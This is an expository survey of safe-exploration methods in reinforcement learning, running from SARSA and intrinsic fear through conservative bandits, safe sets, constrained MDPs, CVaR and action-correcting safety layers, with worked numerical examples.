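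Q-learning always updates an estimate with the highest estimate available in the next state. SARSA instead uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA is named after the five values its update rule uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It differs from Q-learning only in that the next action, a′, may be a random exploratory step.

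Suppose the agent moves right along the edge to a square that is ten steps from the goal. From there, the best action is worth −10. Going up or left is worth −12, because it wastes two steps. Going down is worth −113, which is the penalty of 100 plus another 13 steps from the start. Q-learning considers only the best action, so it moves its estimate towards −1 − 10 = −11. With ε at 0.1, a SARSA agent takes the best action 92.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time. On average, it moves its estimate towards:

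−1 + 0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) ≈ −13.7

The agent's random steps at a single square cause the difference of 2.7. This difference accumulates along the edge because each square's estimate depends on the next square's. Walking one row higher adds only two steps to the route, so SARSA learns to take the longer path.

Q-learning learns the edge route, which is the best route for an agent that never makes a random move. During training, though, the agent does move randomly, and with ε at 0.1 it has roughly a 22 percent chance of falling each time it crosses the ten squares above the cliff. In the standard experiment, Q-learning therefore collects less reward during training than SARSA, even though it learns the better final policy. Q-learning accounts for randomness in the world, such as a gust of wind that pushes the agent sideways, but not for randomness in the agent's own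 choices.

SARSA's caution has limits as a safety method. The agent learns about the −100 penalty by falling, so SARSA reduces repeated accidents but doesn't prevent the first. The caution also fades as ε decreases, and if ε gradually reaches zero, both SARSA and Q-learning end up taking the path along the edge. Clipping removes most of the caution too. If the designer clips the penalty for falling to −1, a fall is no worse than an ordinary step except that the agent has to walk back, and SARSA's average in the example becomes −11.2, almost the same as Q-learning's −11.

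A more pessimistic rule goes too far the other way. García and Fernández describe a variant of Q-learning that replaces an estimate only when the new evidence is worse:

Q̂(s, a) ← min(Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′))

One unlucky outcome can therefore lower an estimate permanently. When Gaskett (2003) tried this rule on a cliff task with random outcomes, the agent became extremely pessimistic. SARSA weighs a fall by how often it happens, so it can still take a route where a fall is possible but very unlikely.

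### Avoiding erratic actions

Risk-directed exploration tries to reduce accidents by making an agent less likely to choose actions with erratic outcomes. Gehring and Precup, in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, argue that an agent that has to stay safe should seek out states where it can more easily predict the effects of its actions. They call such states more controllable. To measure this, they use the size of the prediction error, δ:

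C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a))

The score C moves towards the negative of the average error size, so an action with predictable results has a score near zero and an erratic one has a large negative score. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q + wC, where the weight w sets how much predictability matters.

Suppose a steady action is worth 5 and has no prediction error. An erratic action is worth 6 on average, but each outcome is 10 above or below the estimate. With w at 0.2, the erratic action's total eventually drops to 6 − 2 = 4, and the agent prefers the steady one. But the agent has to learn C from experience. If C starts at zero, α′ is 0.1 and the value estimates don't change, the agent takes the erratic action seven times before it switches, and one of those outcomes could be the crash the method was meant to prevent.

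García and Fernández identify this delay as the main drawback of risk-directed exploration, because the agent needs protection starting with its earliest steps. They report that Gehring and Precup applied the method successfully to a helicopter hovering task from a reinforcement learning competition. Their account gives no crash counts, so it does not show how many accidents the method prevented.

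They also describe an earlier method by Law (2005), which fits risk into the softmax formula. It gives each action a risk score U, based on how unpredictable its outcomes are and on its expected return. The agent then replaces Q in the formula with:

p(1 − U) + (1 − p)Q

The designer picks p between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent ignores risk, and at 1 it ignores the ordinary value estimate. This method and Gehring and Precup's both make some actions less likely than others, but neither sets a limit on the probability of an accident.

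Unpredictability is also an imperfect sign of danger, because an action that always wrecks the robot is predictable. Once the agent has learned what the action does, the prediction error goes to zero and only the low value estimate keeps the agent away. García and Fernández make a related point with a small grid from earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for every other step, and entering an error state ends the attempt without a penalty. A policy that heads straight for the error states has no more variance in its return than one that heads for the goal, so a risk measure based on variance doesn't distinguish the dangerous policy from the safe one.

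### When an agent forgets a disaster

So far, exploring less has reduced accidents but slowed learning. An agent that uses a neural network can also forget what it learned from an accident. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) found that deep Q-networks learned to avoid disasters but later started having them again.

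An agent that stores a separate estimate for every state and action keeps its low estimate for a fatal action until it tries that action again. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its estimates, so training on one situation can change its estimates for others. Mnih and colleagues' DQN trained on random samples from its million most recent frames. Once such an agent has avoided a disaster for long enough, newer frames replace every example of it in memory. Training then no longer keeps the estimates for the disastrous states low, and the policy can drift back towards them. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it disappears from memory along with the example. Keeping every past experience doesn't solve it either, because disasters become an ever smaller share of the training data.

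They demonstrated the problem on a task they called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the player's position, so it increases up the hill, but a player who goes beyond either end falls off. The best policy is to go right below some point and left above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy and avoided falling, but as training continued, it switched to always moving right and fell off repeatedly.

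The remedy, which Lipton and colleagues called intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the program puts the states just before it into a permanent store of dangerous states and the earlier states from that attempt into a store of safe ones. It trains the second network on equal numbers from both, so old disasters never drop out. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent then moves its value estimate towards:

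r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state, and λ is its weight. On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a λ of 40 and treated the five steps before a fall as dangerous. Every agent with the second network stopped falling within 14 attempts.

The length of the warning mattered. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, an ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. Some agents with intrinsic fear also failed many times when the warning was five steps, because that was too late to save the pole. Agents with a 20-step warning did far better than the ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without the second network, and found no improvement.

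Lipton and colleagues got less uniform results on Atari games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate. They suggest that it may have found a policy that traded lives for points. A penalty for danger is still part of the reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

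They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the penalty. If ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1, the second network is accurate, and the best policy enters dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time (a different ε from the exploration rate), the loss is at most λε per step. With λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε at 1 percent, the limit is 0.005. With the same ε and the λ of 40 from Adventure Seeker, it is 0.4, which is large compared with the maximum reward of 1.

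Because of the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe, exploring less isn't always safer for a neural network. Random steps near a cliff cause falls, but they also keep examples of falling in the agent's memory. If a designer lowers ε until the agent almost never falls, the network may lose the examples that kept it away from the edge. Their experiments don't measure how strong this effect is, because they compare agents with and without intrinsic fear, not agents with different exploration rates. The agents were also small networks on simple tasks, so the results are evidence that forgetting can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it happens in larger systems.

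Intrinsic fear has the same limitation as SARSA and risk-directed exploration, because the agent has to suffer catastrophes before it can learn to predict them. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to address this by giving the agent examples of danger in advance. Their agent stores short image sequences that lead to a fatal outcome, each with an assigned value. As it explores, it compares its last few images with the stored ones, and the closer the match, the larger the penalty.

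Sanchez and colleagues tested this on Sidewalk, a simulated task in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Entering a fatal state ends the attempt but gives the agent no negative reward to learn from. They report that the agent learned to avoid such states and solved the task. Changing the threshold at which the penalty applies produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. One simulated task is limited evidence, and the method assumes that the examples are completely reliable. It also relies on someone who already knows what is dangerous, as do methods that start the agent from a safe baseline policy.

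## The case for exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

A robot beside a drop will soon fall if it moves at random one step in ten, but the same exploration rate would do no harm in the middle of a large floor. On this view, where the agent explores matters most, so it should start from a baseline policy, try departures from it, and go further only when its data show that the next step is acceptable. Designers often already have a baseline, such as the machine's existing controller or a cautious policy trained in a simulator. Some methods limit how much reward the agent may lose compared with the baseline, while others limit which states it may enter.

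### Paying for experiments out of savings

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem with a fictional company whose website earns a little money from every click. The manager wants to try new page designs but cannot afford to be more than 10 percent below current revenue at any point. In the bandit version, one action is the current design and the others are the alternatives. After every round, the agent must satisfy:

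reward earned so far ≥ (1 − α) × reward the baseline would have earned so far

The designer picks α, the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may lose. Here it is 0.1.

Suppose the current design earns 1 per round, and after 90 rounds the company tries a new design that earns nothing for ten rounds. The total after 100 rounds is 90, exactly the required 90 percent of what the old design would have earned, so the company has to go back to the old design. Wu and colleagues call the surplus over the required minimum the budget. Each round of the old design adds 0.1 to it, and each worthless round removes 0.9. A new design that earns 0.5 removes only 0.4 per round, so the same 90 rounds would allow 22 rounds of it. A design that earns more than 0.9 adds to the budget and can run indefinitely.

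This arithmetic works only if rewards have a lower limit. If one bad round could lose 1,000, the agent would need about 10,000 baseline rounds before it could risk that loss, and if losses had no limit, it could never accumulate enough reward. Wu and colleagues assume that every action's average reward is between 0 and 1. A designer could impose a limit by clipping rewards at −1, but the constraint would then let the agent risk the same loss of 1,000 after only 19 baseline rounds. Even when rewards really do have a lower limit, the constraint protects only the agent's total reward. If wrecking a robot scores 0, the wreck counts the same as any other round that scores 0.

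The simplest way to satisfy the constraint is to play the baseline until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the whole run, and then switch to that algorithm. If that maximum loss is R and the baseline earns μ₀ per round on average, building the budget takes about R/(αμ₀) rounds. In each of those rounds, the agent loses reward if the baseline isn't the best action. Its worst-case regret is therefore roughly R/(αμ₀), or 20R if α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5.

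Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, mixes saving with exploring. In each round, it finds the action that an ordinary UCB method would choose. It then works out a pessimistic estimate of what the budget would be after that choice:

ξ = Σ (low estimates of the actions taken so far) + (low estimate of the proposed action) − (1 − α)tμ₀

Here t is the number of rounds, including this one. The agent takes the proposed action if ξ is at least zero and plays the baseline otherwise. Any action that earns more than 90 percent of the baseline's reward adds to the budget while the agent learns about it, so the agent never has to build up the budget for the whole run in advance. Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint then adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, and that no algorithm can avoid such a term. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reaches a similar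 result for agents that learn only from comparisons between two options, and concludes that the extra regret from the safety constraint becomes negligible over a long run. This doesn't hold for a short run, since the agent may spend much of it building up the budget.

The guarantee in *Conservative Bandits* concerns average rewards, so actual revenue can still drop below the limit through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the agent actually receives. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α of the baseline's, so high rewards in earlier rounds can't make up for a round that the agent expects to be worthless. This is closer to what a safety engineer would want, because good past performance doesn't make a crash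 acceptable.

All of these methods assume that the baseline is available in every round and still works as well as before. This assumption holds for a web page but often fails for a machine. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later states, returning to the baseline may not restore the budget immediately. Suppose a warehouse robot's baseline policy is safe in the aisles, but an experiment leaves the robot halfway down a loading ramp. The baseline policy may need many steps to bring it back, or may never have been tested on a ramp. The designer of such a robot has to limit where it can go.

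### How a safe set grows

A safe set is the collection of states that the agent has good reason to consider safe. The agent starts with a small safe set, explores only inside it, and uses its measurements to expand the set.

To extend the set, the agent needs a model that predicts what lies outside and also indicates how far to trust the prediction. Many methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested point a best guess and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near existing measurements and large far from them. In a simple case, where it is 1 before any data and the model uses a common bell-shaped measure of similarity, a single measurement reduces it at distance d to:

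σ(d) = √(1 − exp(−d²) / (1 + v))

If the measurement noise has a variance v of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 at the measured point and to 0.80 one unit away, but is still practically 1 three units away. The agent then draws a band of several standard deviations around each best guess, wide enough that the truth very probably lies inside it everywhere. It judges safety by the worse edge of the band.

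*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes the procedure for a rover that has to collect samples on unfamiliar ground. Suppose any steepness above 0.55, a slope of about 29 degrees, is unsafe, and steepness changes by at most 0.08 from one map square to the next. The rover's measurements show that the steepness of its own square is at most 0.40. The ground one square away can therefore be no steeper than 0.48, which is safe. Two squares away it could reach 0.56, so the rover may not go there yet. After a few more measurements, the rover lowers the bound for its own square to 0.30. The ground three squares away can then be no steeper than 0.54, so the rover can certify squares there as safe without having visited them.

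Even if a square has a gentle slope, the rover adds it to the safe set only if it can get there from the current safe set and back using only certified squares. Otherwise, the rover might be unable to get out again. A flat-bottomed pit with steep sides, for example, fails this test.

The rover also has to decide where to measure next. It keeps a second, optimistic set of squares that could still turn out to be safe. It drives to the certified square with the widest band among those that border an uncertified square in this second set. The new measurements narrow the band, more squares qualify, and the cycle repeats until the remaining uncertainty inside the safe set is below a threshold chosen by the designer. The rover starts to pursue reward only after this, and it stays inside the certified area.

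The proof of safety is short. The starting squares are safe by assumption, and each later square is safe if the bounds used to certify it are correct. All the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the rover never enters an unsafe square. Murali and colleagues set δ to 0.05 in their experiments, which allows up to a 5 percent chance that a bound fails somewhere. A designer with only one rover would want a much smaller δ, which would widen the bands and slow progress.

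Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, with a weighted average of nearby measurements. They compared the two approaches on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, mapped from orbit, in which about a sixth of the squares were too steep. Their method never broke the safety limit, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes broke it once during exploration. Their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for the earlier method. However, a difference of one violation on one map is weak evidence that their method is safer. The simulated rover also knew exactly where each move would take it, which a real rover on loose ground would not.

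### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A rover designed only to avoid danger would have no reason to leave its starting square. Optimistic estimates of reward give it a reason to explore places it has little data on, but on their own they would also send it over a cliff. Several recent methods therefore combine optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost, the separate measure of harm in a constrained Markov decision process.

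Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a policy prior, which is a cautious baseline policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. It also learns a model of the environment, using several neural networks whose disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Before each action on the real machine, the algorithm checks whether:

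cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the prior < d

The pessimistic cost of each future step is its predicted cost plus a penalty for model uncertainty. If the discounted sum of these costs is below the limit d, the agent takes the action that its own policy proposes. Otherwise it follows the prior.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, and an agent that has already incurred a cost of 4 plans to take a tight corner. The model predicts that the corner and everything after it will cost 3, and the uncertainty penalty adds 4. The total is 11, so the prior takes over and drives the wide way round. After the agent has driven more nearby, the networks' predictions differ less and the uncertainty penalty drops to 2. The total is then 9, which is below the limit, so the agent may try the corner.

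The agent practises inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage, and gets a bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. This bonus is the optimistic half of the method. A practice run ends when the prior would take over on the real machine, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The agent therefore does best by finding ways to earn more than the prior would without triggering it. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early ending, costs remained high on two simulated tasks, and the agent didn't learn to depend less on the prior.

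They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt, and that total regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts. The proof requires strong assumptions. The prior must satisfy the limit under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. The designer must know how abruptly the machine's behaviour can change from one state to a neighbouring one. Someone must also reset the machine between attempts.

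The baseline must also leave some slack. In a related method, Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a fixed margin, whichever plausible model is true. If the baseline costs 10 and the limit is 10, the agent has no room to try anything whose cost it doesn't know. In the bandit problem, α provides the slack. With α at zero, the agent could play the baseline forever and never build up enough slack for a single risky round.

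### Results in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including making a humanoid walk, steering a small robot past hazards and driving a race car. They trained each prior on a version of the task with the wrong physics, to imitate the gap between a simulator and reality. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limit. It also remained safe when they added random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full control range, even though they had trained the priors without disturbances.

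They then trained a remote-controlled race car directly on the track to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. Over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and satisfied the cost limit throughout. It could have touched tyres and still met the limit, because the limit applies to the average total cost, and a gentle bump adds little to it. The cost of each collision is the car's kinetic energy at that moment. Limiting average impact energy is sensible for a model car, but would not be if the obstacles were people.

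In a separate simulated test, the prior helped with learning as well as safety. The goal was half its usual size, and agents that learned their policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 attempts. A hand-written rule that braked in dangerous situations kept the agent safe, but the agent learned more slowly than with a prior that could already reach a larger goal.

Vignola and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that the pessimism itself prevents violations. Their algorithm draws many plausible models of the machine and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within the limit under all of them. They compared it with a version that checks only the average model. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the full method stayed within the limit in every training round and came close to the best possible reward, while the average-model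 version exceeded the limit on both. On a real race car, the full method again improved on the prior and stayed within the limit, while the other version incurred higher costs.

The formal guarantee does not really cover that car, however. It requires enough sampled models that at least one is close to the truth. The required number M is:

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)))

D is the number of quantities that describe the machine's state, B limits how wrong the initial model can be, and φ grows as the designer asks for a closer match. With δ at 0.05, B at 2 and φ at 3, a machine with one state quantity needs about 440 models, and a machine with four needs about 1.5 billion. The car's controller receives 45 numbers at each step. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models work in practice. They used a small group of neural networks for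 the car, so the evidence for its safety comes from three repetitions of the experiment, not from the theorem.

### Cooling a data centre

Google has used a simpler form of the same idea in a working data centre. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that regulates temperature and airflow on a server floor by adjusting fans and the flow of cooling water. The agent first learned how the equipment responds by varying the controls at random. Engineers kept each control within a fixed range and limited how much it could change from one step to the next. After a few hours of exploration, the agent had a model good enough to run the cooling more efficiently than the existing controllers.

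The random choices took no more account of consequences than those of epsilon-greedy, but the engineers had removed the dangerous options beforehand. They could do this because they knew the cooling system well and had only a few kinds of control to limit. A server floor also warms gradually, which leaves time to correct a bad setting. Helicopter operators have much less time, and keeping each control within its own safe range would not rule out a fatal combination.

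### The cost of caution

An agent that waits for proof that an action is safe may never take it. Yang and colleagues measured how serious this problem can be, using a method that permits no safety violations. They calculated the largest region in which an agent with perfect knowledge could stay safe indefinitely, then checked how much of it their agent explored. In the simplest task, the agent controls the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The designer must supply a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the effect of an action can change between similar situations, much like the limit of 0.08 on the rover's terrain. The true value of the constant in this task was 1.73.

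| Assumed smoothness constant | Share of the safe region explored |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 percent did no harm, but overestimating it by 16 percent stopped exploration almost completely. With the higher constant, measurements inside the safe set ruled out too few possibilities outside it, so the set could hardly grow. Less initial knowledge had a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues halved the radius of the initially known region, the agent explored only 0.4 percent of the safe region. It explored 52 percent on a pendulum task with the default settings, and 96 percent on a task of steering a unicycle round an obstacle.

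Yang and colleagues advise designers to start with a constant that is too high and lower it gradually, but never below the true value. This is difficult because a designer who needs the advice does not know the true value. Erring high is still safer, because an agent whose constant is too low may certify as safe a state that destroys it. If the constant is too high, the agent stays in a corner, undamaged, and the designer can see that it is stuck and try again.

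McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in a small maze. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but has a small chance of a very high one, while a long path has a fixed cost within the limit. A cautious agent should take the long path, but the one they tested took neither. They think it overestimated the long path's cost and didn't explore enough to correct the estimate. Their remedy is to make the agent optimistic about the cost of unfamiliar places too while it explores. They report that it then finds the long path, and that it balances reward and cost better in simulated robot tasks and a simulation of building energy management. But the agent loses the protection that pessimism provides during training, so the method is much better suited to a simulator, where the aim is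 a cautious final policy, than to a machine that can break.

Better data can reduce this excess caution. SOOPER, for example, used its prior less and less as training went on. In the bandit problem, the designer can also adjust the level of caution through α. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that a larger α lets the agent explore more.

Vignola and colleagues prove that their agent finds a nearly optimal policy only among those it can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. No amount of data helps it reach a better policy outside that set. For example, every policy between two safe ways of driving may lead to a crash. Similarly, a rover that starts on one of two plains separated by a ravine will never certify the other as safe, even if it is perfectly safe and has all the best samples.

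## The case for keeping safety out of the reward

Several methods that explore outward from a safe baseline count harm separately from reward. The argument for doing so also applies when there is no baseline. If harm is just one term in the reward, the designer has to decide how much reward would offset a collision, and a wrong guess can make the agent reckless or useless.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for every parcel it delivers. It averages 12 deliveries and 0.2 collisions an hour when it drives fast, and 10 deliveries and 0.02 collisions when it drives slowly. It can also stay parked, with no deliveries or collisions. If the designer subtracts a penalty w for each collision, fast driving earns 12 − 0.2w an hour and slow driving earns 10 − 0.02w. The robot drives fast if w is below about 11 and parks if w is above 500. Only a penalty between those two values makes it drive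 slowly, and the designer can't calculate them without delivery and collision rates that nobody has measured yet.

Later changes to the reward move this range. If the designer doubles the reward for a parcel to speed up learning, the range becomes 22 to 1,000, and a penalty of 15 no longer keeps the robot slow. Clipping rewards at −1 is worse, because it reduces every penalty in the range to 1.

The alternative is to state the limit directly, such as no more than 0.05 collisions an hour. Someone still has to choose that number, but its meaning doesn't depend on how much a parcel is worth.

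### A separate limit on harm

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a cost c at each step as well as a reward r, and has to solve this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the average return of policy π, J_C(π) is the same average for costs, and d is the limit on J_C(π). The agent usually learns two sets of value estimates, one for future reward and one for future cost.

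An agent that maximises reward under a limit tends to use up all the harm it is allowed. With a limit of 0.05 collisions an hour, the warehouse robot earns the most reward by driving fast one sixth of the time. It then has exactly 0.05 collisions an hour and delivers 10.3 parcels instead of 10.

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, keeps reward and safety cost separate in its test tasks. A simulated robot earns reward for reaching a goal or pressing a button, and incurs a cost when it hits an obstacle or enters a hazardous area. Much recent work uses its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which also has tasks where a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit.

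### Raising the price of harm

The most common way to enforce the limit is to turn it back into a penalty and let the training program adjust the size. The agent maximises J_R(π) − λJ_C(π), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of harm. After each round of training, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The penalty λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is under it, at a rate set by η. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with λ at 0 and η at 20, and always finds the best policy for the current λ. It drives fast for the first four rounds, with four times the permitted collisions, while λ climbs by 3 a round. When λ reaches 12, the penalty is high enough to make the robot slow down. This puts it under the limit, so λ falls by 0.6 a round until it reaches 10.8 and the robot speeds up again. From then on, the robot drives fast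 in one round out of every six. It averages exactly the permitted 0.05 collisions an hour, but has 0.2 an hour in each fast round.

The Lagrangian method permits violations by design, both while its penalty weight is settling and afterwards. In practice, an agent needs many steps to respond to a new weight, which prolongs the violations. A refinement called PID Lagrangian also raises the weight in response to the current excess over the safety limit and how fast that excess is growing, which reduces the overshoot and the swings.

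Constrained policy optimization (CPO) doesn't wait for a price to adjust. It keeps each new policy close to the last one and looks for the change that gains the most reward while the predicted cost stays within the limit. But its guarantee leaves a lot of room for error:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here φ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from taking one step with the new policy instead of the old one. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets φ to 0.01, γ to 0.99 and the cost limit to 25 in its experiments. With those settings, the cost can exceed the limit by up to 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the cost won't exceed 165, though actual costs may be much lower.

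### Underestimated costs

Gao and colleagues argue that agents also break their limits because they underestimate danger. When an agent is over its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated danger, which is often one whose estimate is too low by chance.

Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so the agent expects a cost of 9 on average. With four such actions, it expects about 8.3. The agent then uses these low figures to update its estimates for earlier states, which makes those estimates too low as well.

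Gao and colleagues compared the costs estimated by agents trained with CPO and PID Lagrangian to the real costs, averaged over 1,000 attempts. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several tasks. This is a serious fault in a constrained method, because the agent relies on its estimate to keep costs within the limit.

Their remedy, called MICE, stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours in the store. Before rescaling, the extra cost is:

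√(Σ ξ / (l² + ξ))

The distance to each stored state is l, and ξ is 0.001. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a stored state at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.09. The training program also compares the estimates with the costs the agent incurs, and raises or lowers the weight of the extra cost to correct the remaining error.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with six random seeds and 10 million steps for each. On the four tasks with a speed limit, its average cost never went above 25 during training. On the four navigation tasks, it exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods did, and its reward was similar or better. Replacing MICE's extra cost with a constant reduced the agent's reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. The benefit therefore seems to come from adding cost where there is danger rather than from making the agent more cautious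 everywhere.

"Zero violations" in these results means that the average cost stayed under 25, so the robot could still have acted unsafely at times. Like the agents with intrinsic fear, MICE also has to visit unsafe states before it can store them. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the store from existing records in fields such as autonomous driving, where collecting examples of unsafe states would be too expensive.

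### Average cost and worst cases

Even an agent with perfect cost estimates can meet a limit on average cost and still risk a disaster. In the small maze from McCarthy and colleagues, the short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the long path costs 4. The limit is 5. If the guard appears 15 percent of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit. An agent with a limit on average cost took the short path in all ten training runs.

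Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the overall average with the average of the worst cases:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≥ F⁻¹(1 − α)]

X is the total cost of an attempt, and F⁻¹(1 − α) is the cost that only a fraction α of attempts reach or exceed. When α is 0.05, the agent must keep the average cost of the worst 5 percent of its attempts within the limit. That average is 20 on the short path, so only the long path is acceptable.

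CVaR still doesn't rule out very rare disasters, because it is also an average. If the guard appeared in one attempt out of 200, one tenth of the worst 5 percent of attempts would have a cost of 20 and the rest would have a cost of 2. Their average is 3.8, so the agent could take the short path again. The designer can choose a smaller α, but the agent then has fewer examples for estimating the cost. The cautious agent that sometimes got stuck in this maze used an existing CVaR method. It found the long path in 60 percent of runs when the guard appeared 15 percent of the time, but in only 30 percent of runs when the guard appeared 10 percent of the time.

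McCarthy and colleagues also ran a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot has to reach a series of goals without touching obstacles. They set a limit of 10 unsafe steps per attempt. After 5 million training steps, an agent with an ordinary limit had a reward of 35.1 and averaged 15.5 unsafe steps, so it hadn't met the limit. An agent with a limit on its worst half of attempts had a reward of 33.8 and averaged 5.0 unsafe steps overall and 8.7 in its worst half. In this task, the stricter limit reduced unsafe steps by about two thirds and reward by only about 4 percent.

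The trade was less favourable in a harder task, where the robot has to press the right button while some obstacles move. With a limit on the worst quarter of attempts, both the existing method and McCarthy and colleagues' more optimistic one ended slightly above 10. All these figures are for the finished policies and don't include the harm done during training.

### Blocking an action before it happens

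Multipliers and CVaR change what the agent wants to do. A safety layer leaves the agent's aims alone and corrects its actions just before the machine carries them out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed one for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling systems. It predicts how a safety reading, such as a temperature, will respond to the next action:

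next reading ≈ c + g · a

Here c is the current reading, a is the list of control settings, and g is how strongly each setting affects the reading in the current state. A small neural network learns g beforehand. If the prediction is above the limit C, the layer makes the smallest change that brings it back:

a* = a − kg, where k = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g))

Suppose a server room is at 24.5 degrees and has a limit of 25. To save energy, the agent proposes to cut the fans by 0.6 units. Each unit of cut would raise the temperature by 2 degrees at the next step, so the predicted temperature is 25.7 degrees. The formula gives a k of 0.175, so the layer reduces the cut to 0.25 units, which leaves the room at exactly 25 degrees.

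Dalal and colleagues compared this layer with penalties on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent moved a ball towards a changing target inside a bounded region. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a target between walls. The penalty applied whenever the agent came within some margin of a boundary. It was −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship, about as large as the task reward. They tried six margins for each task. After every training attempt, they ran a test attempt, and they counted how many test attempts ended at a boundary.

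When agents were trained with penalties, a significant share of attempts ended in a safety violation at every margin, and no single margin was best across the tasks. The safety layer prevented all violations in ten runs on each task. It also helped the agents learn faster, because attempts no longer ended early. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned a reasonable policy.

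This is strong evidence for the safety layer but weaker evidence against penalties. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but not the size of the penalty, so they didn't test whether a much larger penalty would have worked. The safety layer also had a head start because it had learned from 1,000 attempts with random actions before the count began. Each attempt ended if it crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare this to a real plant, where a cautious backup controller takes over when a reading gets too high. Without such a backup, the count of zero would leave out the accidents needed to train the layer.

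The method also assumes that one corrected action is enough to avoid harm. This works for temperatures, which change slowly, but it can fail for a fast vehicle. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, a crash is already unavoidable, but a layer that checks only the next tenth of a second has nothing to correct because the car won't reach the wall in that time. Dalal and colleagues deal with momentum by making the layer intervene some distance before the real boundary.

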